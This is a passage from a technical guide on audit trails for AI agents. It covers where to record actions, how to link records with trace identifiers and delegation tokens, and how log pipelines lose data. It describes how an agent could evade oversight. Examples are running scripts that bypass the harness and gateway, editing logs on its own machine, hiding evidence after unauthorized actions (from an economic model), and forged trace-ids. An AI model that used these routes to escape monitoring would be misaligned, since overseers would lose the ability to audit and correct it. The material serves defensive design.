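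Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once. By 10 July Copilot's behavior had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still showed that engineers were trying to reproduce the fault. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would follow on 17 August. It rated the defect "important", one grade below "critical", and issued no CVE identifier, the public reference number that organizations use to track known vulnerabilities. Its reasons were that customers did not need to do anything and that the rating was too low. According to Korman, Microsoft told him on 14 August that it had no plans to notify customers.

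The German technology news site heise reports in *AI assistant* (2025) that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had already drawn attention to the defect at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Some customers may therefore have relied on incomplete logs for a year.

Accounts differ on what was missing. Korman calls the log empty, heise describes an empty log entry, and Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes an entry that lacked the file's name. If the last account is right, an auditor who counted entries would have found one for every exchange, so coverage would have looked complete. Only a search for everyone who had read a particular file would have given a wrong answer.

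Most of the evidence comes from Korman himself. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* lists only his article as a report. Office 365 IT Pros repeated the test after the fix and found the files listed in the record. This supports the claim that the fix works, but it can't show how many earlier records were incomplete.

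Korman does not report that Microsoft explained the cause. Since the phrasing of a request could change the log, the software may have compiled its list of files from the finished answer, when it should have recorded each file as Copilot opened it. Customers also had no second record to check. Korman notes that when Copilot reads a file, the log by design shows a Copilot interaction and no ordinary file access from SharePoint, which stores the files.

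### The harness

The harness is the best single place to record most of the fields in the shop's list. It receives the employee's approval, sends the payment call and handles the retry, so it can put all three in one record. In the sixteen frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, the harness was also the only component that wrote a record, so anything it missed was not recorded elsewhere.

A record made in the right place can still lack important details. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the checker could do little more than flag risky types of action.

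The harness also misses actions that its own code does not carry out. If the agent can run shell commands, it can start a script that contacts the payment service directly. The harness then records that the agent ran the script, but not that the script paid out $84.

Even inside the harness, a tool call may bypass the checkpoint. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) describes an attempt to time the safeguards in a working product. When the agent followed a fixed procedure, its tool calls never reached the permission check, so the check produced no measurements. The product ran the check only when it authorized free-form tasks.

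Anyone who maintains the harness or has write access to the disk where it stores its records can alter them, including the agent if it can edit files on the same machine. Shah and Kathrotia therefore keep the audit log apart from the session history, which the harness truncates when it undoes an agent's steps. Their design assumes that nobody has compromised the harness and that the operator does not rewrite the stored log. It does not solve attacks that steer the agent toward an action the harness doesn't log or flood the harness with events.

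Recording in the harness takes very little time. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), writing an audit record to a file on a laptop took 76 to 86 microseconds. Passing each record to the operating system immediately, instead of leaving it in a buffer, added about 10 microseconds. The test did not force the data onto the physical disk, so a power cut could still have destroyed the latest records. A database write takes longer. *Persona-Execution Separation* measured a median of 6.34 milliseconds over 20 writes in one product.

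### A gateway for every tool call

A gateway is a separate program between the agent and its tools. It receives each call, checks it against the shop's policies, forwards or blocks it, and records the decision. A different team can run it under a different account, so a mistake in the harness does not automatically damage the gateway's log. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a gateway for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside software. This gateway keeps a hash-chained log of every tool call and inspects the tools' replies before the agent receives them.

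Aegis, the firewall mentioned earlier, is another such gateway. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, explain how it handles a call:

1. A developer adds one line of code, which modifies the software libraries through which the agent's program communicates with the model.
2. When a reply from the model contains a tool call, the modified library pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway.
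3. The gateway extracts the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of risky content and applies the organization's policies.
4. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, who can read the full arguments before deciding. The agent checks for an answer every two seconds, for up to five minutes.
5. Aegis adds the decision to a signed, hash-chained trail.

The software supports 14 agent frameworks: nine in Python, four in JavaScript or TypeScript, and one in Go. Yuan and colleagues measured the delay over 1,000 consecutive calls with the gateway on a local machine. The median was 8.3 milliseconds, 95 percent of calls took at most 14.7 milliseconds, and 99 percent took at most 23.1. A chart in the paper shows slightly different values, including a median of 8.1, but the difference is too small to matter. The measurement steps they list do not include a person's decision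 or writing the signed record, and a gateway on another network would take longer to reach.

They also sent 500 harmless calls through Aegis, which wrongly flagged 6 of them, or 1.2 percent. All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition that resembled a known attack. The shop's agent might write such a query to find an order by its number or customer email. At the same error rate, a shop making 10,000 calls a day would face 120 false alarms daily. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a collection they had assembled, but they concede that it may miss new kinds of attack. Nian and colleagues, some of whom developed Aegis, acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen these results.

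A gateway can't record calls that don't pass through it. Yuan and colleagues exclude calls made outside the modified libraries, so Aegis would miss a payment by a script that the agent had started. Their design implies that it would also miss an automatic retry, because the harness repeats the payment call without a new reply from the model. The shop can make the gateway unavoidable by storing the payment service's password only there and blocking direct connections from the agent's machine. *ElephantBroker* (2026) instead adds a second check between the agent and the model to catch tool calls that bypass the check in the agent's software.

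Another gap is in recording delegation. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis captures the immediate executor and the session but not the full chain of delegation, and they consider capturing it across different frameworks an open problem.

The gateway's record may also misdescribe what a call does. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a tool's description may omit hidden capabilities or side effects. If a tool called "refund" also closes the customer's account, a record of only the name, arguments and reply may not show the closure.

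Writing the log takes little time here too. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a policy check and log entry together took an average of 23.7 microseconds, almost all of it for the log entry. The larger drawback is that every refund now depends on the gateway. If it breaks down, the shop has to stop refunds or let them through without the gateway's record.

### The operating system and the network

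The operating system can record each file a program opens, each new program it starts and each network address it contacts. These records cover the script that escaped both the harness and Aegis, because a script on the agent's machine needs the operating system to reach the payment service. A record at the edge of the network has a similar advantage. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) explains that controls are placed there because most of an agent's actions that change something eventually require an outbound request.

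These records contain little about the purpose of an action. Encryption hides the contents of the payment request, so a refund of $84 looks almost the same as one of $8,400. *AgentTrust* (2026), which proposes checks on individual tool calls, calls protections at this level "too low-level". The records are also bulky, since one tool call may involve hundreds of file and network operations. An administrator, or an agent running with an administrator's rights, can switch off the recording or edit the log. The shop should therefore give the agent a restricted account and send the log to another machine.

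*Governed MCP* (2026) addresses the lack of detail by building a tool gateway into the operating system, where it can read each call's name and arguments. Adding an audit entry took 0.73 microseconds. When a language model also evaluated each call, the whole process took about 358 milliseconds, which limited the system to about 2.8 calls a second. A team that wants only a record can leave out the model and avoid almost all of that delay.

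### The service acted upon

The payment service's own record is the strongest evidence available of whether $84 left the shop's account, because it is made where the refund happens. The service records the refund whether the request came from the harness, a stray script or an employee, and the shop's agent cannot edit that record unless the service lets its customers do so.

The service's record is weak evidence of why the money left. It doesn't include the broken kettle or the employee's decision, and it may identify the agent only by the shop's account. If the harness blocked an earlier attempt to refund $200, the service never received the request, so an auditor who relied on the service's record alone would conclude that the agent had never tried to make that refund.

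The shop's access to the records also depends on the service's terms, which can be restrictive. Microsoft, for example, leaves audit logs for other companies' AI applications off by default, charges for them by use and keeps them for 180 days. Before launch, the shop should export a sample from its payment service and check the fields, the retention period and the price.

### Why evidence has to survive concealment

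An audit can explain a bad refund afterwards, and the prospect of an audit may prevent the refund if it influences what the agent does. In a working paper of October 2026, the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model when this would happen. According to Market Business News, a provider in their model sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect the agent's work. The agent can take an authorized or an unauthorized action, and after an unauthorized one it can spend effort hiding what it did.

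In the model, more frequent inspection deters some agents from breaking the rules but gives those that still do a stronger reason to hide the evidence. A fall in the detection rate among the remaining violators therefore does not show that the problem has gone away.

Infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in the model if three conditions hold. Evidence of a violation must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must not know before it acts whether it will be audited, and the provider must be able to build a strong enough penalty into the agent's objective.

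A calculation much simpler than their model shows why the condition on evidence matters. Let *g* be the agent's gain from a violation, *p* the chance of an audit, *s* the chance that the evidence survives and *F* the penalty. The agent expects to lose from the violation if *p* × *s* × *F* is greater than *g*. Suppose the gain is 1 and the shop audits one refund in 20, so *p* is 0.05. If the evidence survives 80 percent of the time, any penalty above 25 makes the violation a losing choice. If it survives 1 percent of the time, the penalty has to exceed 2,000, and if the agent can always erase it, no penalty is large enough. Gans and Holden likewise find that when an agent can easily erase all the evidence, higher penalties alone cannot guarantee detection.

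They also consider a task that cannot be solved, where the agent gets credit only for finishing. The agent may then prefer breaking the rules to stopping, since at worst it loses a reward it would not have received anyway. Giving credit for stopping or for disclosing a problem changes this incentive.

All of this is theoretical, since Gans and Holden did not measure how deployed agents respond to audits, and a real agent may not weigh penalties in this way. A business that rents a model from another company usually can't set the model's training objective, but it can decide where to keep the evidence and who can erase it. Records outside the agent's reach are useful to an investigator even if they deter nothing.

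### A rule for combining two capture points

Because each capture point has gaps, the shop needs two for any action that could do serious harm. How much the second one helps depends on how often both miss the same event. Suppose each misses 2 percent of refunds. If their failures are independent, both miss the same refund 4 times in 10,000. If half of each point's failures have a shared cause, both miss the same refund at least 100 times in 10,000. Two unreliable records that fail for separate reasons can therefore miss fewer refunds than two more reliable ones that fail for the same reason.

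*Mandato* (2026), a proposal for a gateway that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, includes a plan to measure such gaps. Its developers intend to deliberately restart the gateway and interrupt its services, then calculate what share of the calls observed at the receiving end also have a log record. They aim for 100 percent and would treat any gap as a defect. The proposal contains no results yet, but the shop can run the same comparison on its own trail.

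A workable rule is to make one record in the harness, where the approval and context are available, and another at the last point the action must pass before it takes effect. The two recording systems should share no code, passwords, administrators or storage, and the agent should not be able to alter either record. That last point is the payment service for the refund, the mail server for the confirmation email, and the operating system for a file deleted on the agent's machine, whose log should be stored on another machine.

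Before relying on a pair of records, the shop should check whether any single fault, password or person could remove the same event from both. Aegis and the harness are a poor pair for catching a script that pays out money directly, because both can miss it. Even the records from the harness and the payment service stop being independent if the shop copies both sets to its store through the same forwarder and keeps no other copy, because one expired password could then stop both from arriving.

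## Linking records across agents and services

Even if the harness and the payment service both keep good records of the $84 refund, the two records need a shared value to prevent the linking failure described earlier. The software has to put that value into both records at the time of the refund.

### The refund as a tree

The shop's records could use six identifiers.

| Identifier | Example | What it joins | Question nobody can answer without it |
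|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 5181 | Nothing by itself, but other records can refer to it | Which entry does a later correction apply to? |
| Session | chat 310 | Everything in one conversation with the customer | Had the customer already asked about this order? |
| Trace | run 7732 | All records of one piece of work | What else happened during this refund? |
| Parent event | 5178 | An event and the event that led to it | What caused this call? |
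| Tool call | call 3 | The model's request, each attempt to carry it out, and the result | Which request does this result answer? |
| Delegation chain | the shop, agent A, agent B | An action and everyone who passed on authority for it | On whose behalf did agent B send the email? |

Parent identifiers let the reviewer arrange the nine records of run 7732 as a tree. The numbers that don't appear belong to other customers' runs.

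```
5171  customer's request
├─ 5173  order lookup
├─ 5175  approval request
│   └─ 5176  employee's approval
├─ 5178  tool call "refund"
│   ├─ 5180  payment attempt 1, outcome unknown
│   └─ 5181  payment attempt 2, accepted, PS-66120
└─ 5184  task handed to agent B
    └─ 5185  email to the customer
```

Record 5181 also refers to the record before it, 5180, but this shows only the order in which the harness wrote them. Both attempts have 5178 as their parent because both carried out the same tool call. The refund depended on two events in different branches, the tool call and the employee's approval, but a tree gives each event only one parent. The approval reference in record 5181 therefore links the refund to the approval.

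Suppose agent A had also asked agent B to notify the warehouse, and the customer received the warehouse's message. If record 5185 is missing its parent identifier, the trace identifier still places the email in run 7732, but the reviewer can't tell which of the two handovers led to it. Agent A may have given the wrong address, or agent B may have confused the two tasks. If the record is also missing its trace identifier, a search for run 7732 returns eight records and the run appears to end without an email.

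### Matching records by time

Without a shared value, the reviewer has to search the payment service's log for a call made at about the right time. Suppose other agents use the same account and their calls arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second. The chance that none of them falls within a window of *w* seconds, leaving the reviewer with only one candidate, is e^(−λ*w*).

At 0.1 calls a second and a one-second window, the match is unique about 90 percent of the time. At 20 calls a second, the chance of a unique match is e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion. The reviewer would find about 20 other candidates on average, and a guess would be right about 5 percent of the time.

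A narrower window helps only if the clocks are accurate enough. The window would have to shrink to about 5 milliseconds to get back to 90 percent at 20 calls a second, but the payment call took two seconds, and the two systems may have recorded different moments of it. Matching on the amount is more useful. If one call in 500 is for exactly $84.00, competing calls arrive at 0.04 a second, and the match is unique about 96 percent of the time. Matching on the amount stops working when a faulty batch of $84 kettles produces hundreds of identical refunds in one afternoon.

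A shared identifier avoids all this, provided that every program passes it on. The refund has five hops where the identifier could be lost: from the harness to the refund tool, from the tool to the payment service, from the harness to agent B, from agent B to its mail tool, and from that tool to the mail service. If each hop keeps the identifier 98 percent of the time, about 90 percent of runs stay fully connected (0.98^5). If each hop keeps it 90 percent of the time, only 59 percent of runs do. To keep 99 percent of runs connected, each hop has to keep the identifier about 99.8 percent of the time.

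These figures assume that hops fail independently and at random. In practice, a tool that lacks the code to pass on the identifier will lose it every time. If four hops always work and one never does, the average success rate is 80 percent but no run is fully connected, so the shop should measure each hop separately.

### W3C Trace Context field by field

The standard format for passing a trace identifier between programs comes from W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a recommendation of the World Wide Web Consortium. A program puts the identifier in an HTTP header, a line of information that accompanies a web request. The header is called `traceparent` and looks like this:

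`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | 00 | The version of the format |
| trace-id | 0af7…319c | The whole trace, as 16 bytes written in 32 hexadecimal characters |
| parent-id | b7ad…3331 | The caller's current operation, as 8 bytes written in 16 characters |
| trace-flags | 01 | A set of switches, of which this version uses only "sampled" |

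The sampled flag shows only that the caller may have kept performance data for this trace, so the shop shouldn't use it to decide whether to write an audit record. An optional second header, `tracestate`, can hold up to 32 entries, in which different tracing products keep their own identifiers.

A program that takes part in the trace keeps the trace-id, replaces the parent-id with the identifier of its current operation, and sends the new header with its outgoing requests. The next program therefore receives the identifier of the operation that called it. A simple relay may pass the header on unchanged.

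If the header is missing or invalid, the receiving program starts a new trace. For example, the format allows only lowercase letters, so if a tool writes the parent-id in capitals, the next program ignores the header. The shop then has two traces instead of one, and no error message. This is reasonable for performance monitoring, where a lost connection does little harm, but in an audit trail it is an unreported failure to link records. One sign of it is a trace that begins with a payment, since something must have caused the payment.

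W3C has been preparing a second level of the standard, which its *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) listed as a Candidate Recommendation, a late draft stage. The charter includes plans to carry trace information in replies as well as requests. OpenTelemetry, an open-source tracing project, explains that the new level also adds a flag for trace-ids whose last 56 bits are sufficiently random. The 2021 version recommends random identifiers but gives programs no way to indicate that they used them.

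### From the harness to the payment service

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which can also connect programs on one machine without HTTP. MCP therefore puts trace information inside the message. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July, reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` for this information in the message's `_meta` field. The `baggage` entry uses a W3C format for extra values that an application wants to send. According to an MCP design note, developers have to use exactly these names, because adding a prefix would break traces and log matching.

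For the second payment attempt, the identifier would travel as follows:

1. The harness uses trace-id 0af7…319c for run 7732 and gives the attempt the identifier b7ad…3331. It puts both in the `_meta` field of its call to the refund tool.
2. The refund tool records its own operation under the same trace-id, with a new identifier, 00f0…02b7, and with b7ad…3331 as the parent.
3. The tool sends the payment request over HTTP. The `traceparent` header contains the same trace-id and 00f0…02b7 as the parent-id.
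4. The payment service may store the trace-id, ignore it or start a trace of its own. Its reply contains its own reference, PS-66120.
5. The harness saves PS-66120 next to the trace-id, which keeps the connection even if the payment service has thrown the trace-id away.

MCP doesn't require clients to send trace information, but those that do must use the standard format. Software support varies. The Ruby software kit described in Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* passes the three trace values to the tool unchanged, but the developer has to connect them to a tracing system. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, adds the values to outgoing tool calls. With the 1.x versions of the official Python package, however, Strands can join a tool server's records to the trace only if the server runs in the same process as the agent. A Go package documented on pkg.go.dev (2026) has tracing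 functions that safely do nothing when telemetry is off, so a single setting can stop tracing without disrupting any tool call.

MCP's other identifiers are poor substitutes. A request ID only has to differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests, so the number 2 may recur hundreds of times a day, including on different payments. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client has to repeat the call under a new ID, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). One payment can therefore have two request IDs. The idempotency key stays the same across retries, so it shows that both requests were for one payment. A client's name for itself is also poor evidence of identity, because the protocol doesn't verify it.

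The July version also removed sessions and the header that identified them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A shop that used this header to group its records now has to create its own session identifier. When a tool needs a person's approval, it now returns a request for input, and the harness repeats the original call with the answer attached. The previous version had a dedicated identifier for exchanges in which the person answers on a separate web page. The current version leaves the server to put its own identifier in a field called `requestState`. In the kettle example, the approval number should go into the records of both calls, or the reviewer may see an unanswered question and an unexplained second call.

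MCP also has a logging feature that lets a tool server send messages to the client, but it was never suitable as an audit trail. Under the current rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), a server may send log messages only for requests in which the client asks for them, and even then it doesn't have to. A message has a severity level, an optional name for its source and free-form data, but it doesn't need a trace identifier. The PHP SDK described in Model Context Protocol's *Logging* forwards only the message text, so an order number that a developer puts in the accompanying context never reaches the client.

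The July version deprecates this feature, so it still works but new software should not adopt it. It could be removed as early as 28 July 2027. The specification directs developers to standard error output or OpenTelemetry instead, and the guide to the Model Context Protocol Python SDK confirms that the protocol itself has no replacement. Tool servers therefore need a separate route for their audit records.

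### Agent and tool spans in OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry publishes naming rules so that different products describe the same kind of operation in the same way. It records each timed operation as a span, which has its own identifier, a trace-id and usually a parent. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines operations that include `invoke_agent` for running an agent and `execute_tool` for a tool call. In the refund, a span called `invoke_agent refund-agent` would be the parent of `execute_tool issue_refund` and of `invoke_agent mailer`. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, relies on these names to display an agent's work as a timeline.

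An agent span can include the agent's identifier, name and version, and a conversation identifier that corresponds to the session in the shop's list. But the conventions require only the operation name and the model provider in every case. They call for the other fields only when those are applicable or available, so a product can follow the conventions and still leave out the agent's identity.

The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.39 added rules for MCP. Version 1.41 then required a tool span's name to include the tool's name, and separated calls to remote agents from calls within the same program. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to their own repository. Before the move they had "Development" status, meaning field names could still change. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists the MCP fields that moved with them, including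 a session identifier that the July version of MCP no longer supplies. A shop that builds on the conventions should note their version in its records, or a search on a renamed field will miss older refunds.

None of the fields for agent calls identifies the employee who approved the refund or the person who delegated the work. TinyFish criticizes the conventions for this omission, arguing that they help developers find out which software ran but neglect auditors, who want to know who authorized it. The shop can add its own fields to record these people, but other companies' software won't be able to interpret them.

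### Why a trace identifier does not prove authority

Any program that sees a trace-id can copy it, and W3C warns that attackers can forge matching trace-ids to make monitoring data unusable. Suppose a faulty script copies the trace-id of run 7732 into a payment request for $840. The payment service's record then appears in the same trace as the employee's approval of $84. A reviewer who checks only that the run contains an approval will accept the $840 payment along with the $84 one.

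To check authority, a service needs something it can verify. This is usually an access token, a short-lived credential in which an authorization server states who the holder is and what the holder may do. OAuth is the common standard for issuing such tokens. One of its extensions, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in 2020, covers programs that act for someone else. The confirmation email could use it like this:

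1. Agent A holds a token that lets it work on order 20417 for the shop.
2. Agent A hands over the email task. Agent B sends A's token to the authorization server together with a token that proves B's own identity.
3. The authorization server checks whether its policy allows this and issues a new token that works only at the mail service.
4. Agent B presents the new token. The mail service verifies it, sends the email and can copy the chain into its own record.

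The relevant part of the new token would be:

```
"sub": "kettle-shop",
"act": {
  "sub": "agent-B",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-A" }
},
"scope": "email.send"
```

The first `sub` is the party for whom the work is done, the outer `act` is the current actor, and the inner `act` is the actor before it. So agent B is acting for the shop after receiving the task from agent A. Under RFC 8693, a service uses the token's main fields and the current actor to decide whether to allow the request. The earlier actors are included only as information for uses such as auditing, and play no part in that decision.

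Token exchange doesn't guarantee a chain, because the standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the shop and the mail service can't distinguish agent B from the shop itself. Even if the token contains the full chain, a mail service that logs only the first `sub` won't record the rest. The shop has to check a record from the service to find out whether it logs the whole chain.

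Kühlewind and Birkholz propose sending trace and authorization data together. They see W3C Trace Context as a possible basis, but incomplete without identity, delegation and authorization state. Their sample token has an audit section with the trace identifier, the parent identifier and a plain list of the delegation chain, and another section with the permissions and their expiry time. HTTP headers could carry the same information, but a header is only its sender's assertion, while the authorization server's signature protects a token against changes. The draft keeps the verifiable chain in OAuth's `act` field and uses the plain list for tracing. A later specification would have to define how to reconcile the two if they disagree.

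Permissions also change during a run, so the auditor needs to know which ones applied at a given moment. The draft's sample records, which all have the same trace identifier, show why. At 10:00 an agent creates a calendar event, at 10:01 it gives another agent permission to send email, and at 10:02 the user extends the first agent's calendar permission from reading to writing. These records are meant as separate examples of a format. If they came from a real run, an auditor would have two findings that the trace identifier alone would not reveal: the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before the recorded approval, and it passed on an email permission that no record shows it had.

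### Shared service accounts

However good the shop's delegation chain is, it ends at the payment service if all agents and employees share the shop's account there.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want each agent to have its own short-lived credential, tied to a key that the agent generates and keeps. The credential would also show whether its holder is an AI agent, a conventional program or a client that a person operates. The shop can do this for its own services, but an outside payment service may offer only one account per customer or charge for additional ones.

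In that case, the shop can give the password only to a gateway. The gateway verifies which agent is calling, writes the run identifier into the payment's reference field if the service has one, and saves PS-66120 with the agent's identity. Attribution is reliable only if nobody else has the password, so the shop should change it when the gateway takes over, because old copies may remain in scripts and settings files. Employees who make refunds by hand need a different account.

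### Where links usually break

Traces often break at queues. If agent A leaves the email task in a queue for agent B to collect later, the HTTP header doesn't travel past the queue, so the stored task has to include the trace context. W3C leaves the format for systems other than HTTP to separate specifications. When agent B collects 50 tasks at once, a single parent can't represent all of them, so the batch record should refer to each task. OpenTelemetry spans can hold these additional references, called links.

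Scheduled jobs have no incoming request to take an identifier from. If the payment service is down and the harness postpones the refund until 02:00, the job will start a new trace then unless the harness stored the original trace identifier with the job. The original token will probably have expired by then too. The record should therefore include the original run, the approval and the new authorization the job ran under.

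If the payment library retries a failed request by itself, the harness records one attempt while the payment service records two. The idempotency key links these records, but the shop should still turn off the library's retries and let the harness make and record them.

Parallel branches can produce wrong links, which are harder to notice than missing ones because the tree still looks complete. For example, an agent may look up the order, the delivery and the customer's history at the same time. If the harness keeps the current parent in one shared variable, each branch overwrites the value the others need, and some records end up under the wrong parent. Each branch should have its own copy of the context.

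Reused identifiers merge unrelated records, which is the opposite problem to a broken trace. For example, a harness that creates one trace-id when it starts and never changes it will join thousands of customers' refunds into a single run. Among a billion random 16-byte identifiers, the chance that any two are the same is about 1.5 in 10^21, so a duplicate almost certainly means a software fault or a forgery.

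Clocks on different systems can also differ. Suppose the harness sent the payment request at 14:07:29 and got the answer at 14:07:31, but the service's log records the refund at 14:07:26. Sorted by time, the refund comes before the request that caused it. Parent identifiers preserve the right order, and the reviewer can use the matched records to estimate the clock error. The service must have handled the request between 14:07:29 and 14:07:31 by the harness's clock, so its own clock was 3 to 5 seconds behind. The reviewer can apply this correction to other records from about the same time.

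The shop can't control what another company does with its identifier. It should exchange references with that company, as it does when it saves PS-66120, and keep a sample of the other company's records to check that its own reference appears there. Kühlewind and Birkholz want both sides to record a handover in enough detail that each can understand it without access to the other's systems. One option in their draft is for agents to send each other copies of their records over their existing connection. This avoids a separate channel, but each store belongs to the operator of an agent under audit, so it provides less independent evidence than an outside store.

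### Global identifiers and privacy

If the refund carries the same trace-id everywhere, the payment service and the mail company can compare logs and learn that they served the same customer on the same matter. W3C acknowledges that a service could link requests this way and draw conclusions about the caller, but calls such concerns "theoretical rather than practical". Kühlewind and Birkholz disagree, writing that operators of ordinary tracing systems routinely use trace data for capacity planning and account profiling, and that it is also useful to attackers for reconnaissance.

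They cite no cases, but their concern is better founded for agents than for the web requests W3C had in mind. W3C's header consists of random numbers, and the standard forbids personal information in it, whereas the audit context for agents deliberately adds the identities of the user and every agent involved.

The shop can easily apply one of the draft's remedies, pairwise identifiers that differ for each service, to its traces. When a request leaves the company, the harness creates a new random trace-id for that service and stores it next to run 7732. The payment service and the mail company receive unrelated values that only the shop can connect. W3C permits restarting a trace at a boundary but asks for as few restarts as possible, because each one breaks the trace for anyone without the shop's list.

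The main objection to pairwise identifiers is that if the shop loses the list or refuses to share it, a customer with a complaint can't trace the refund through the other companies, even if they all kept good records. Encryption lets an outside auditor trace it without the shop's list, since each service can store an encrypted identifier that only the auditor can decrypt. The harness has to encrypt the identifier separately for each service, with a new random element each time. Otherwise, two companies would hold identical encrypted values and could match them without knowing what they contain.

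Neither method hides the rest of the record. If the payment service and the mail company both store the customer's email address, they can match the refund to the confirmation by address and time, whatever identifiers the shop uses, so the shop also has to limit the personal data it sends to each.

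## Delivering records without losing them

Record 5181 contains the amount, the approval and the payment service's reference, but it must pass through the audit pipeline before a reviewer can find it. Some stages discard records by design when they run out of room or time.

### Where records disappear

| Stage | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The process ends before it sends its latest records | Writing each record to disk first |
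| Sampling step | A setting keeps only one run in ten | A separate path for audit records |
| Forwarder's queue | The queue is full and rejects new records | A larger queue, on disk |
| Forwarder's retries | The forwarder gives up after a time limit | A longer limit, or none |
| Login to the store | The forwarder's password or certificate has expired | An alert weeks before the expiry date |
| Store's checks | The record is too large or has the wrong format | A separate place for rejected records |
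| Storage | The store reaches its quota and refuses new records or deletes old ones | A warning well before the limit |
| Search index | The record is in the store, but searches don't find it yet | A notice of how far the index has got |

Suppose a harness sends its records every five seconds. A crash at a random moment loses two and a half seconds of records on average. That is 1,250 records for a system that makes 500 a second, while the shop, which makes only 10,000 a day, would usually lose none. But crashes don't happen at random moments. If the payment service's reply contains something the harness can't handle, the harness crashes right after the refund and loses the record of it. Code that sends the remaining records at shutdown doesn't help if the power fails or the operating system kills the process.

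Sampling suits performance data, but in an audit trail it hides rare events. If the agent makes three unapproved refunds in a month and the shop keeps 10 percent of runs, the chance that it keeps no record of any of the three is 0.9^3, or 73 percent. Sampling each record separately is worse, because the chance of keeping all nine records of run 7732 would be one in a billion. A forwarder that handles both kinds of data needs to send audit records through a path that skips sampling.

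Size and format checks can reject records that are valid under the harness's own rules. A customer's photo of the broken kettle could push a record over the size limit, or the store might require the amount as a number and receive "84.00 USD". Resending the same record will fail again, so the forwarder should move it to a separate place, with the error message attached, where someone can correct and resend it. The shop also needs an alert when a record arrives there so that someone knows to check it.

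When a source's password expires, none of its records are delivered. Elastic, which makes a widely used search database, lists invalid credentials, network errors and overload as causes of failed deliveries.

A store at its quota can refuse new records or delete old ones to make room. Deletion is harder to notice, because a reviewer who checks each morning that the records of yesterday's refunds arrived won't see that last year's are being deleted.

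An indexing delay loses no records at first, but it can mislead a reviewer. If the index is 20 minutes behind, a search at 14:15 for the 14:07 refund returns no result, and the reviewer may report a missing record that will appear by 14:30. The delay can also lead to lost records, because the forwarder's queue fills up when the database can't index data fast enough. Elastic names this as the most frequent cause of persistent delivery failures.

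### How a queue fills

The OpenTelemetry Collector is a program that receives records from applications and forwards them to one or more stores. OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* describes how it copes when a store is unreachable, and OpenTelemetry's *exporterhelper* (2025), which documents the component that manages the queue, lists the settings. By default, a batch of records goes through these steps:

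1. The Collector accepts the batch and puts it in a queue in memory. The queue holds 1,000 batches, whatever their size.
2. One of ten senders takes the batch and tries to deliver it, allowing five seconds for each attempt.
3. If the failure looks temporary, the sender waits about five seconds and tries again. The waits grow to about 30 seconds, with some random variation.
4. After five minutes the sender gives up and discards the batch. If the failure looks permanent, it discards the batch immediately.
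5. Other batches wait in the queue in the meantime. Once the queue is full, the Collector rejects new ones.

Because of step 4, one bad record can cause the loss of many valid ones. If the store refuses a batch of 100 records because one amount is badly formatted, the Collector discards the other 99 as well.

A large company's agents might produce 500 records a second, in batches of 100. The queue then holds 100,000 records and fills in 200 seconds. During a 30-minute outage, the agents produce 900,000 records. If no other limit applies, the queue keeps 100,000 of them and the company loses the other 800,000.

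The five-minute limit also applies, but it hardly changes this total. Ten senders can discard at most 60 batches in half an hour, or about 6,000 of the oldest records, and newer ones take their place in the queue.

The same limit matters much more to the shop, which produces about 208 records in half an hour. If the harness sends each record as its own batch, the ten senders can discard up to 60 records without setting off a full-queue alert, because the queue is never more than about a fifth full.

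Operators can set the time limit to zero so that the Collector never stops retrying. They can also enlarge the queue and make a full queue block the application until there is room. Blocking suits a source that can wait, such as a file, because the records stay there until a program reads them. Axoflow's *What happens to your data when a receiver endpoint of the OpenTelemetry* reproduces an error message recommending that a program reading records from a file slow down to avoid dropping them. Dynatrace points out that the program also has to save its position in the file, or it may skip or repeat records after a restart.

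The Collector can keep its queue on disk so that the queued records survive if it crashes. At 500 records a second and 2 kilobytes each, a day's records take up about 86 gigabytes. But the default limit of 1,000 batches also applies to a queue on disk, so even with a 100-gigabyte disk, the Collector starts rejecting records once the queue reaches 0.2 gigabytes. Holding a full day's records requires raising the limit to 432,000 batches. The shop needs only 20 megabytes a day, so a month's buffer would fit on almost any machine.

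The forwarder also needs time to catch up after an outage. If the store can take 600 records a second and 500 new ones keep arriving, the backlog shrinks by only 100 records a second. After a 30-minute outage the backlog takes two and a half hours to clear, and after a full day it takes five days. If a second outage starts during those five days, the buffer is already partly full.

A disk can also fail or fill up. For the most important data, OpenTelemetry recommends a message queue such as Kafka, which can store records on several machines until the receiver collects them. Kafka deletes records after a set period, whether or not the receiver has collected them. If Kafka itself is unreachable, the Collector again depends on its own buffer.

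Companies that package the Collector change its defaults. Bindplane sets the queue size to 5,000 batches. Elastic left the queue off by default in versions 9.0 to 9.2 of its software, which ignored any other queue setting until the operator turned the queue on. The shop should check the settings of the version it runs and not rely on the general documentation.

### Counters that report drops

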